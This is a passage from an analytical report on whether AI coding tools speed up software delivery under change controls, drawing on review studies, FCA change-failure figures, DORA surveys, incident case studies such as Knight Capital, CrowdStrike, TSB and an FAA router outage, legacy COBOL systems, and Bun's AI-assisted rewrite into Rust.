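Most respondents had used AI for reviewing too, and 68 per cent of those asked said it made them faster. Yet people who used it were slightly more likely to struggle with the volume. The researchers suspect that overloaded reviewers turn to AI, not that AI overloads them. A survey taken at one point in time can't confirm that, and only 9 per cent of the people invited responded.

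Something similar happened in open-source projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that after adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10 per cent more pull requests, with about 14 per cent more comments on each. Changes written by humans and reviewed by the AI tool were merged sooner, but contributors also submitted more changes. Faster review can attract more submissions, which leaves maintainers no less busy.

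Other studies of public code suggest that AI-written changes often meet little delay, but their findings differ on how much scrutiny those changes get. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged pull requests from each of the five agents it examined faster, on average, than those from humans, even though changes from four of the agents attracted more comments. People may give agents easier tasks, which would explain some of the speed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the merged changes that humans wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

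*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a much higher rate of review. It covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and counts a change as reviewed if a human other than its author formally reviewed it. Organisations reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that showed some trace of it.

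*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows why such results conflict. Over half of merged changes by AI agents had no human review in mid-2025, but that share fell to about 14 per cent by early 2026, the same as for human-written changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common instead. The results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. When a developer tells an agent to write something and then checks the result, that check could count as a review or as an author checking their own work. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if it counts as a review, and less if it doesn't. A bank has less freedom to choose between these definitions because of Article 17's rule on independent approval.

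### Did delivery improve at all?

Some writers claim that AI has not improved delivery. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reports that in data on more than 10,000 developers, merged pull requests rose by 98 per cent and review time by 91 per cent, while organisations' delivery metrics stayed flat. If that is right, review absorbed the entire gain.

But Farrag's paper is a review of 67 sources, and these figures come from a 2025 analysis by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. The analysis used primary data from Faros AI's own customers, but the vendor has an interest in showing that companies need better measurements. The figures also predate the agents that became common in late 2025 and 2026. They justify looking for a bottleneck in review, but they don't establish that delivery did not improve.

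The newer studies point to a smaller gain rather than none. Demirer et al. found that releases rose, but the percentage increase was a sixth of that for commits. Merged pull requests more than doubled in the study by He et al., although merging a change is only one step towards putting it into production.

### Banks and government agencies

These results all come from software companies, open-source projects and independent developers. None of the studies measured how long changes took to reach production at a bank, a power company or a government agency before and after its programmers began using AI. The FCA's figures on British financial firms are from 2019, so they cannot show whether AI has made delivery faster since.

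The nearest evidence from government is a study by Stray and co-authors, cited by He and colleagues, of developers at a public-sector organisation. It found no significant change in productivity with GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. The study examined how much developers produced, not how long approval took, so it provides little evidence of how much controls slow developers down.

When the amount of code tripled at the customer-support company, managers let about a third of changes through without human review. A bank under Article 17 could not leave that many changes without independent approval, so it would have to hire reviewers, let changes pile up, or persuade its supervisor that a program can approve them. Its reviewers might also approve changes without comment, as many of the company's did. Article 17 sets no minimum review time, and an independent colleague's approval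 after thirty seconds leaves much the same record as one after an hour of reading.

Banks also delay changes for reasons other than reviewers' limited time. A quarterly deployment window delays three hundred changes as long as it delays one hundred. Faster coding might therefore greatly increase the number of changes that go live at a bank each quarter, as long as the bank can review and test them all, but leave the waiting time almost unchanged. If a release of three hundred changes breaks something, engineers also have three times as many possible causes to check as in a release of one hundred.

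### What if review becomes faster too?

The 1.43 limit assumes that only coding gets faster, which is the strongest reason to doubt that review will hold software back for long. In an invented example, writing code takes 30 per cent of the time; the controls (review, approval and waiting for windows) take 40 per cent; and deciding what to build and trying it out with users take 30 per cent. Making only the controls ten times faster would speed up the whole process 1.56 times, compared with 1.43 times for instant code. Combining the two would speed it up 2.94 times. A bank with slow controls may therefore gain more by speeding up approval than by buying better coding tools.

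Organisations that are free to speed up development by dropping human review have so far made different choices. Newman and colleagues describe how OpenAI and StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling access to servers, have built systems in which AI agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM's instructions to its agents forbid human review of code. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and Debian, a volunteer project that produces an operating system, require human review of every change.

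There are also milder options. The developers Newman and colleagues surveyed found it especially helpful when their organisation gave reviewers time and support, and when authors and automated tools did more checking before a change reached a reviewer. The researchers recommend that companies require authors to put their changes through a round of AI review before submitting them. If reviewers in the queue example could clear each change in half the time, they could handle all 200 a week and no backlog would form. At a bank, changes would still have to wait for June unless management also changed the schedule.

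Automation can also fail to remove the constraint if people still have to make the hardest decisions. An AI reviewer may find a rounding error in seconds, but someone at the bank still has to decide whether small businesses should pay the fee, and take responsibility if they complain. If that decision takes a product owner half an hour per change, the number of product owners will limit how many changes the bank can approve once the number of code reviewers no longer does. About 71 per cent of Newman and colleagues' respondents said their reviewing had already shifted towards such broader questions of design and purpose.

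The clearest test of whether review still limits an organisation would be to give extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams and see whether those teams put more changes into production over the next few months. If they did not, the limit would lie elsewhere, perhaps in testing or in a shortage of things worth building.

Without an experiment, one could check whether the time from finished code to production stays short as the number of changes rises. The share of changes that get a substantive review would also have to stay the same, since otherwise the company may just be reviewing less. The customer-support company fails this test: that share fell by almost half, and the changes that still got a substantive review took longer than before the surge. An organisation that handed review entirely to AI would instead have to check whether its changes caused more incidents than before.

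For a bank, convincing evidence would be that the typical time from finished code to live use fell from months to days, with independent approval still in place and no increase in serious incidents. More pull requests would not show this, nor would a survey in which programmers say they feel faster.

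## Do review and approval stop bad changes?

A bank can safely speed up approval only if the steps it drops were not preventing failures. The fullest evidence from regulated firms is the FCA's February 2021 review of changes that British financial firms made in 2019. AI coding tools were not yet common in 2019, so the review shows how the controls worked on code that people wrote.

### What British financial firms' records show

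The FCA asked 23 firms (eight wholesale, eight retail and seven insurance) for 18 figures each on their changes and incidents. Four more firms provided their complete logs. An incident here means an unplanned interruption to a service, a drop in its quality, or a fault that has not yet affected it.

| Type of change | Changes in 2019 | Incidents they caused | Incidents per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
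| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 2,600 | 3.8 |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | About 500 (calculated from the rate) | 1.5 |
| All | Over 1 million | 13,767 | 1.6 |

The overall figures are inconsistent, unlike those for major changes. At a rate of 1.6 per cent, 13,767 incidents imply about 860,000 changes, not the reported total of over a million. The review's annex also gives the number of incidents as nearly 20,000. Perhaps only some totals include the four extra firms. The overall rate is between about 1.4 and 2.3 per cent, depending on which totals one combines, which is still well below the rate for major changes. A pilot study of four firms' changes in 2018 found a rate of 1.1 per cent.

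Customers could notice 14 per cent of the incidents, or about 80 a year at each firm. Failed changes caused only 7.4 per cent of these incidents, but 24 per cent of those that firms classed as high severity.

Firms had fewer failures if their governance arrangements had been in place for over a year, if they managed risks continuously, and if they spent between half and three quarters of their IT budget on change. Over 90 per cent of the firms used some legacy technology. Those that relied on it heavily had more failures, partly because it is hard to tell what a change to an old system will affect. They also made more emergency changes.

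Firms that frequently released small changes did better than those with long release cycles, but this depends partly on whether one counts incidents per release or in total. Suppose a firm replaces one large quarterly release, which causes one incident, with twelve weekly releases that cause two. Its failure rate falls from 100 to 17 per cent, but its customers experience twice as many incidents. The FCA's score also included the severity and length of incidents, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

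All these correlations come from about two dozen firms. The review found that firms using more DevOps, in which the same team writes and runs the software, had slightly more failures per change, but the FCA drew no conclusion from this because the sample was too small. The findings on governance, budgets and legacy systems rest on much the same sample, so they should be read with similar caution.

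### Does a board that approves almost everything filter anything?

The change advisory boards approved over 90 per cent of major changes, which Osborne Clarke, a law firm, described as a tendency towards "rubber-stamping". The approval rate alone can't support that conclusion, because most changes are harmless and even an excellent board would approve them.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how many bad changes the boards could have stopped. Suppose they reviewed all the major changes, approved 90 per cent, and each incident came from a different change. They then rejected about 7,600 changes and approved the other 68,000, of which 2,600 caused incidents. If every rejected change would have caused an incident, the boards stopped 7,600 of 10,200 bad changes, or three quarters. If they had rejected changes at random, they would have stopped a tenth. At an approval rate of 98 per cent,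 the most they could have stopped falls to about a third.

This estimate leaves out the changes that engineers repaired or withdrew because they expected a refusal. To count them, a bank would have to keep the first version of each change request and compare it with what reached the board.

Boards also coordinate changes across teams. Firms in every sector told the FCA that projects carry the most consistent risk when they depend on other projects. If two teams plan to alter the ledger and the exchange-rate feed on the same night, the combination may fail even if each change works on its own. A board can prevent this by moving one of them to another weekend, but its records will show two approvals and not the failure it prevented.

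Firms send major changes to a board because those changes are risky, so their higher failure rate does not show that boards are useless. Participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the failures on complexity and on changes that teams could not split into smaller parts. The review has no comparison group, so we cannot tell whether the rate without a board might have been 3.8 per cent or 6 per cent.

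Emergency changes went through a shortened procedure and failed slightly less often than other changes. The FCA suggested two possible explanations. Many emergency changes repair something that is already broken, so if the repair fails, staff may record the failure under the incident that is already open. People may also take more care in an emergency. Either explanation could account for the lower failure rate even if the full procedure does prevent some failures.

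A bank that scores the risk of each change from 0 to 100, as ING does, could use its own records to better test whether review prevents failures. If it sent every change scoring 60 or more to a review board, it could compare changes scoring 58 or 59 with those scoring 60 or 61. The two groups should be about equally risky, so if the board prevents failures, the reviewed changes should fail less often.

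### Do teams with outside approval have fewer failures?

*Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a report from the software delivery research programme DORA, surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or near software. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers" if a change advisory board or senior manager had to approve their significant changes. The survey found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

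The first result is weaker evidence against boards than it sounds. DORA sorted teams into performance groups by four measures: how often they deploy, how long finished code takes to reach production, how quickly they restore service after a failure, and what share of their changes fail. The first two measure speed. A board that meets every two weeks slows a team down, which pushes the team towards the low group even if the board never lets a bad change through.

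The second result bears directly on whether approval works, but the survey could detect only large effects. Respondents chose their failure rate from six bands, the lowest of which ran from 0 to 15 per cent. Every average failure rate in the FCA's review falls within that band. If a board cut a bank's failure rate from 4 to 2 per cent, it would prevent hundreds of incidents a year, but the bank would still choose the same band.

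The typical low performer in the survey reported that 46 to 60 per cent of changes failed, about thirty times the overall rate in the British firms' records. The two figures probably measure different things. Banks log every routine change, while someone answering a survey may mainly remember large releases.

It is also unclear whether approval boards cause failures, failures lead to boards, or both. DORA surveyed people at a single point in time, and notes that organisations often add approvals after something goes wrong. The researchers recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample leans towards people who already know DevOps. The link between approval and performance also passed a weaker statistical test than most other links in their model.

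One sentence in the 2019 report describes earlier research as finding a negative correlation between heavy approval and failure rates, which would suggest that boards help. This is probably a slip, because Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes *Accelerate*, the 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, as reporting no correlation between the two.

DORA does plausibly explain how approval could make failures more likely. If each release needs a board's approval, teams release less often and put more changes into each release, which makes each one riskier. The survey data supported this explanation, which also fits the FCA's finding on small, frequent releases.

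Forrester's *The New Change Management* points out that the research compares centralised with decentralised approval and does not test whether a company needs change control at all, although some readers conclude that companies can do without it. In Forrester's own survey, effective change management was associated with better availability, but people whose systems rarely fail may be more inclined to call their procedures effective. Sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, was not associated with better availability or fewer failures.

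DORA's current guidance, which still relies on the 2019 survey, leaves approval to peer review but keeps boards to advise on coordination and on decisions such as whether to accept more risk for an earlier launch. The disagreement over boards is therefore narrower than it looks. The evidence both for and against them is weak, but a board that reviews every change delays changes by weeks.

DORA's more recent surveys concentrate on AI. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that 95 per cent of respondents relied on AI at work, while 30 per cent had little or no trust in the code it generated. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the result as more throughput but often less stability. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about DORA's later work, attributes the dip that follows AI adoption to learning new ways of working, checking AI's code, and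 strain on testing and approval systems built for less code.

More changes mean more incidents, even if quality stays the same. If the firms in the FCA's review tripled their changes, as the customer-support company did with its pull requests, and the failure rate stayed at 1.6 per cent, they would have about 41,000 incidents a year instead of 13,767. To keep the number of incidents steady, they would have to cut the failure rate to about half a per cent.

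### Knight Capital: one server out of eight

Unlike surveys and averages, official investigations sometimes show which control would have stopped a particular failure. Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a technician left new code off one server. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission order that closed the case. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

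Knight had a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. To join a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange, the firm wrote new code for this program. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched Power Peg on again, it would now keep sending orders without end.

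Knight began deploying the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed the last of the eight. When the scheme opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for every minute the program ran.

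Knight did not have a second person check the deployment. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring this could have averted the event. Other groups at Knight had written deployment procedures, but the group that made this deployment did not. A change advisory board would probably not have helped, because it would have seen a request to install working code on eight servers and approved it. A short program that compared the files on the eight servers could have found the difference in seconds.

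Knight deployed the software in stages, but this did not reveal the problem. The exchange's scheme did not open until 1 August, so presumably the servers received no marked orders before then and did nothing unusual.

Knight had several other controls, but none of them stopped the orders. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. A cap on order prices did not cover orders that arrived before the opening. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

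The $2 million limit was only a number for staff to remember, so it had no effect on the program. If it had automatically stopped new orders, it would have capped the program's trading whatever the code did.

The recovery attempt then made things worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which is a normal rollback. But the old version still contained Power Peg, and customers' orders still carried the marker, so all eight servers now ran the faulty function. Returning to an earlier version is safe only if that version still works with the current systems and data.

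This happened despite an SEC rule that had required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders since July 2011. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. Three months after it took effect, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in live trading. According to the SEC, the firm fixed that fault but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) later imposed a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the trading losses had already pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy.

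### CrowdStrike: an update that customers could not hold back

Knight deployed its own code, but on 19 July 2024 computers at companies around the world crashed because of a faulty file installed by their security supplier, CrowdStrike. The file was available for 78 minutes, and Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* puts the number of crashed devices at more than eight million, an average of over 100,000 a minute.

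CrowdStrike's software, Falcon, watches for attacks from inside the core of the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updates Falcon. New versions of the program go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files that describe newly discovered methods of attack went at once to all customers, who could not delay them.

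CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of detection rule that had 21 fields, although the program on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. In testing, and in the first four rules the company released, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value there, so the program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

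CrowdStrike had an automatic check for new rules, but the check and the rule were both based on the mistaken assumption that the program would supply 21 values, so the rule passed. The company had tested the rule type in March but did not run each later rule in the real program before releasing it. It trusted the check partly because earlier rules had worked.

Either of two missing controls would have prevented most of the damage. One was a line of code to prevent reading beyond the end of a list, which CrowdStrike added within a week. The other was staged deployment, which the company has since introduced for these files. If it had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the affected machines, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million, and since the crashes followed almost immediately, staff could have stopped the rollout.

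Customers could keep their machines one version behind, but that setting covered only versions of the program. A bank that used it still received the file, because the file was configuration data. CrowdStrike stressed that the file was "not code", but it still crashed computers. A bank that applies change control only to programs leaves the same gap.

Rollback also helped less here than it does with a faulty fee. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, which protected machines that had not yet received it but did not restart those that had crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines to be back online.

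A bank's reviewers can do little about changes they never see. Most firms in the FCA's review did not effectively track their suppliers' changes. Suppliers caused 18 per cent of the incidents that financial firms reported in 2019, and 22 per cent of those supplier incidents resulted from changes. CrowdStrike's customers had given it standing permission to change how their machines behaved, in return for fast protection. A small file could therefore have an enormous effect without going through any customer's approval procedure.

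Customers can now decide when and where to install these files. A bank that waits a day lets others find any faults first, but for that day it lacks protection against the attacks the file describes.

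## Why are old systems hard to change, and does AI make it easier?

The FCA found that British financial firms that relied heavily on legacy technology had more failed changes. Much of this technology consists of COBOL programs running on mainframes. COBOL is a language from 1959 designed for business records, and mainframes are the large central computers that banks and governments began buying in the 1950s. COBOL is fairly easy to read because its commands resemble English, but it is much harder to find out why a program does what it does and what else depends on it.

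### A missing word in a COBOL program

Suppose the bank's ledger pays savers 2 per cent a year and works out the interest every day, using a line that a programmer wrote in 1987:

    COMPUTE INTEREST = BALANCE * 0.02 / 365

The INTEREST field has room for whole cents only. COBOL drops any digits that do not fit, unless the programmer adds the word ROUNDED. A balance of €1,050 earns 5.75 cents a day, so the customer gets 5 cents. Someone who translates the line into Java, a newer language that banks often choose as a replacement, may well round to the nearest cent, as most people would expect, which would give the customer 6 cents.

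| Balance | Exact daily interest | COBOL program | Java translation | Difference over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 5.48 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents | None |
| €1,050 | 5.75 cents | 5 cents | 6 cents | €3.65 |
| €100 | 0.55 cents | 0 cents | 1 cent | €3.65 |

A tester who tries only €1,000 will conclude that the translation works. If the bank has a million savings accounts, roughly half of them will earn an extra cent a day, which costs the bank about €1.8 million a year.

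The Java version is closer to the exact interest in both cases where the two differ, but it may still be wrong. The programmer may have forgotten the word ROUNDED, or the account's terms in 1987 may have said that the bank ignores fractions of a cent. If nobody kept those terms and the programmer has retired, the code is the only record of the rule, and it does not include the reason. Someone at the bank has to decide whether to preserve the old behaviour and, if they decide it was a mistake, whether the bank owes its customers the cents missing from 39 years of interest.

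### Dependencies, night shifts and scarce people

Other programs may rely on the missing word too. Suppose a program finds dormant accounts by listing those that earned no interest yesterday. A €100 account would be on the list under the old rule but not under the new one. Nobody designed the ledger to mark dormant accounts, but a programmer noticed that the zero was convenient. Software engineers call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, which says that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors. The bank can search its own programs for such dependencies, but it cannot search the tax office's, and it may not know about a spreadsheet in one of its branches.

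Data formats tie programs together even more tightly. Old systems often keep records in files where each item occupies set positions, such as characters 41 to 47 for the interest. If the bank adds a digit to that field, everything after it shifts by one position, and every program that reads the file has to change on the same night.

Many of these programs run as an overnight batch, a fixed sequence of jobs. The ledger might post the day's payments at 1 a.m., then calculate interest, print statements and produce a report for the regulator, all before the branches open. A modern replacement might post each payment as it arrives and calculate interest at midnight. A payment that arrives at 12:30 a.m. would then count towards a different day's balance than in the old system, even though both systems calculate correctly. Replacing one job can therefore mean redesigning the whole batch.

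Old designs also restrict what staff can see. The US tax authority's main system for individual taxpayers cannot show an account in real time, according to *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Spare parts and skilled people run short as well. In September 2024 GAO reported that 105 of the 138 legacy systems used for American air traffic control were unsustainable or potentially so, in part because parts were unavailable and fewer people understood the technology. Agencies struggle to hire people who know COBOL and sometimes have to pay a premium for them. The shortage of skilled people slows replacement as well as maintenance, because the few who understand the old system have to keep it running while they explain it to the team building the new one.

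Before switching over, a careful organisation runs the old and new systems side by side on the same data until their results match. For the savings accounts, a parallel run would reveal the rounding difference on the first night. Rare rules are harder to find. If a special rule applies to one account in 100,000, a comparison of 10,000 random accounts has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The bank can avoid this by comparing every account, but a three-month parallel run that starts in March will still miss a rule for 29 February.

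Running the old and new systems in parallel also means paying for both. Delays to a modernisation programme at the US Department of Education's student aid office kept one legacy system in use longer than planned, at an estimated extra cost of at least $26.5 million.

### Eleven federal systems

To find the federal systems most in need of replacement, GAO asked 24 major agencies to name their three worst. It scored the resulting 69 systems on 16 attributes, including age, programming language, supplier support, security risk and running costs. GAO planned to choose about ten but ended up with 11 because of tied scores. Together, the 11 systems cost about $754 million a year to run. GAO withheld their names for security reasons.

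| What the system supports | Age in years | Oldest hardware | Legacy language | Modernisation plan in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts | 60 | 2 years | Yes | None |
| Tax processing | 59 | 1 year | Yes | Incomplete |
| Health care administration | 55 | 1 year | Yes | Incomplete, finish expected in 2035 |
| Tax processing (another system) | 51 | 6 months | Yes | Incomplete |
| Radiation monitoring | 51 | 16 years | No | Complete, finish due December 2028 |
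| Agriculture department payroll | 41 | None of its own | Yes | Incomplete, finish due 2031 |
| Aeronautical information | 31 | 16 years | Yes | Incomplete, finish due 2030 |
| Commerce department finances | 30 | Unknown | No | Incomplete |
| Biometric records | 30 | 13 years | No | Complete, finish due September 2026 |
| Energy department personnel | 25 | 3 years | Yes | None |
| Dams and power plants | 23 | 23 years | Yes | Complete, finish due August 2027 |

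The four oldest systems that use legacy languages all run on hardware no more than two years old. Their owners have evidently managed to replace the machines but not the programs. At the dams and power plants, the computers are as old as the system, and suppliers no longer support any of the hardware or software.

Seven of the 11 systems have known security flaws that the agencies cannot fix without modernising the systems, so change control is not what delays those fixes.

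Only three of the agencies' plans had all the elements GAO looked for: milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what happens to the old system. But a plan does not guarantee progress. In 2019 GAO named ten critical systems that needed modernising and told eight agencies to write or complete their plans. All eight had done so by April 2024. By February 2025 agencies had modernised three of the ten systems. The Department of Defense finished in the 2020 fiscal year, the Small Business Administration in April 2023 and the Office of Personnel Management in September 2024. On the longer 2019 list from which GAO drew those ten, agencies had modernised 28 of 65 systems and had not started on three.

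The 11 systems are extreme cases, because the agencies nominated their own worst systems and GAO picked the worst of those. We can't use them to estimate how common such systems are, and GAO says the extent of legacy technology in the federal government is unknown. In 2025 GAO asked Congress to consider requiring modernisation plans by law. As of February 2026, GAO had recorded no legislation on this.

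### TSB: five million customers in one weekend

A bank's move to a new system can also fail even when the data is transferred safely. TSB, a British bank, was once part of Lloyds and kept renting Lloyds' computer systems after the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, built a replacement based on the group's Spanish platform. TSB moved to it over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018.

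The customer data arrived intact, but the platform began to fail under real use, and many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble reaching their accounts or making payments. Some could see other people's accounts. TSB did not return to normal service until December. It paid £32.7 million in compensation, and in 2022 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks' financial soundness, fined it £48.65 million.

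TSB's board commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate, and published the firm's report in November 2019. The report traces many of the problems to planning and testing. TSB had originally meant to migrate in November 2017. When it became clear that the platform would not be ready, managers set a new date and worked backwards from it. They also ran test phases in parallel, although the phases were supposed to follow one another. The board did not ask hard enough questions about why a few extra months would be sufficient.

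TSB's new platform ran in two data centres that were supposed to be set up identically, but SABIS tested its performance in only one of them, and the two turned out to differ. Knight Capital made a similar mistake when nobody compared its eighth server with the other seven, but TSB's mistake was much harder to spot because a data centre contains thousands of settings.

TSB also chose to move nearly all its customers at once. If it had moved 50,000 first, the same faults would have affected about 1 per cent of customers. But a gradual move requires the two platforms to exchange data for months, which is expensive and creates faults of its own, and TSB was paying Lloyds for every extra month on the old system. Once millions of customers were making payments on the new platform, rolling back would have meant transferring all those payments to Lloyds' system.

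The US Department of Veterans Affairs had abandoned three attempts to modernise its health records since 2001 before it took the gradual approach with its new system. It installed the system in five medical centres, found that staff and patients were unhappy with it, and stopped the rollout in April 2023. This limited the harm to five sites, but the department had started this attempt in 2017 and, according to GAO, did not announce until December 2024 that it would resume the planned deployments.

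TSB did have an approval step, but the evidence behind it was weak. It asked SABIS to confirm that it was ready, and SABIS sent a letter saying it was, based partly on what its own suppliers expected to be able to do. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that SABIS was ready and was managing its suppliers.

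### One router in Arkansas

A much smaller change caused wider disruption on 13 November 2026, when a contractor installed one router, a device that directs traffic between networks, at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Radar and radio communications then became unreliable at 17 of the 22 American en-route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country for about four hours. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) describes the halt as the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

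The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress an account on 1 December based on a preliminary root-cause analysis, which the agency was still evaluating. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes his account at length. A technician from L3Harris, the company that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, first tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. He returned on 13 November and again had difficulty. Unknown to him, a fault in the main fibre-optic line kept the router from configuring itself properly. He "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said. The router then flooded the backup copper line with messages, and the flood spread through the network.

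The job was part of a routine replacement of copper lines with fibre, not part of the FAA's $12.5 billion modernisation programme. According to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, the new router translates between the old parts of the network and newer digital equipment. Early FAA figures reported by MeriTalk show that the network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which is light traffic for a modern network, and the legacy equipment became unstable. Engineers stabilised the network by blocking the El Dorado site and another in Texas, where a router installed three weeks earlier had also caused problems.

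L3Harris gives a different account, blaming an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent upgrade to fibre. It has asked the manufacturer to change its software. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate hearing that the router was sound and that the contractor had configured and placed it wrongly. He also admitted that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that he asked the department's inspector general to examine both. Both explanations could be partly true, since a router can work as designed and still be incompatible with older equipment.

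The contractor had already completed 68 installations without incident, according to a senator quoted in AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. But if one installation in a hundred went badly wrong, a run of 68 successes would still happen about half the time. The FAA plans to convert more than 3,600 routers, and at that rate about 36 conversions would go badly wrong. A trial of a few dozen sites cannot establish that a change is safe to repeat thousands of times when a single failure can stop air traffic nationwide.

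The FAA had a similar failure in 2009, described in eWEEK's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure*. The same contractor, then called Harris, installed a replacement router with a configuration error during planned maintenance, and pilots had to submit flight plans by fax and email. The agency then adopted procedures to protect the network during design changes. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* quotes Bedford as saying he does not think those procedures have been effective.

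According to him, the most useful controls that day would have been a rule that a technician who fails twice must stop and ask for help, and a limit on how many messages one remote site can send to the rest of the network. On about 60 similar routers, the FAA has since disabled the function that broadcast the messages. It will also reconsider when it maintains remote sites, because it usually does so during the day, when many flights are in the air.

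On Bedford's preliminary account, the immediate cause of the stoppage was an attempt to replace old equipment. Age also contributed, because the old equipment could not cope with the flood and was the reason the network needed a translator. The Trump administration cites the stoppage as proof that the air traffic network is too old and has asked Congress for $50 billion. More money would speed up such replacements, but each one carries some risk of a similar failure.

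### Half a million lines in eleven days

The most impressive evidence that AI can speed up such work comes from Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its command-line tool gets over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes using AI to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which automatically rules out many memory errors. Sumner has an interest in the result because he now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used.

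The old version had 535,496 lines. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files. Up to 64 copies of the model then worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others, which saw only the finished change, looked for reasons it was wrong. The work took 11 days and would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

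The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that translating the code took only about two days. None of the translated code compiled at that point, meaning the computer could not yet turn it into a working program. Most of the remaining time went into fixing about 1,600 compiler errors and getting the tests to pass on six platforms.

Those tests made the project feasible. On one platform, there were 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. They were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so the team could run the same tests on the old and new versions. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any. A bank with a 1987 interest program rarely has comparable tests.

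Even these tests missed some faults. The port introduced 19 known regressions, faults in features that had worked before, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, code inside a Zig assertion, a check that something is true, always runs. The translation used a Rust assertion whose code runs during testing but not in the released program. As with the missing word ROUNDED, a reader would have to know both languages well to notice the difference.

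Bun was easier to switch over than a bank's ledger for other reasons too. One company owned the code, and Sumner decided to merge the new version. The new version did not have to take over decades of customer records, and anyone who disliked it could keep using the old one. The team could also release it gradually. It merged the new code on 14 May, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using it on 17 June. In July, the programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the new version was in wide use. By Sumner's account, hardly any users noticed.

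### Can AI translate COBOL?

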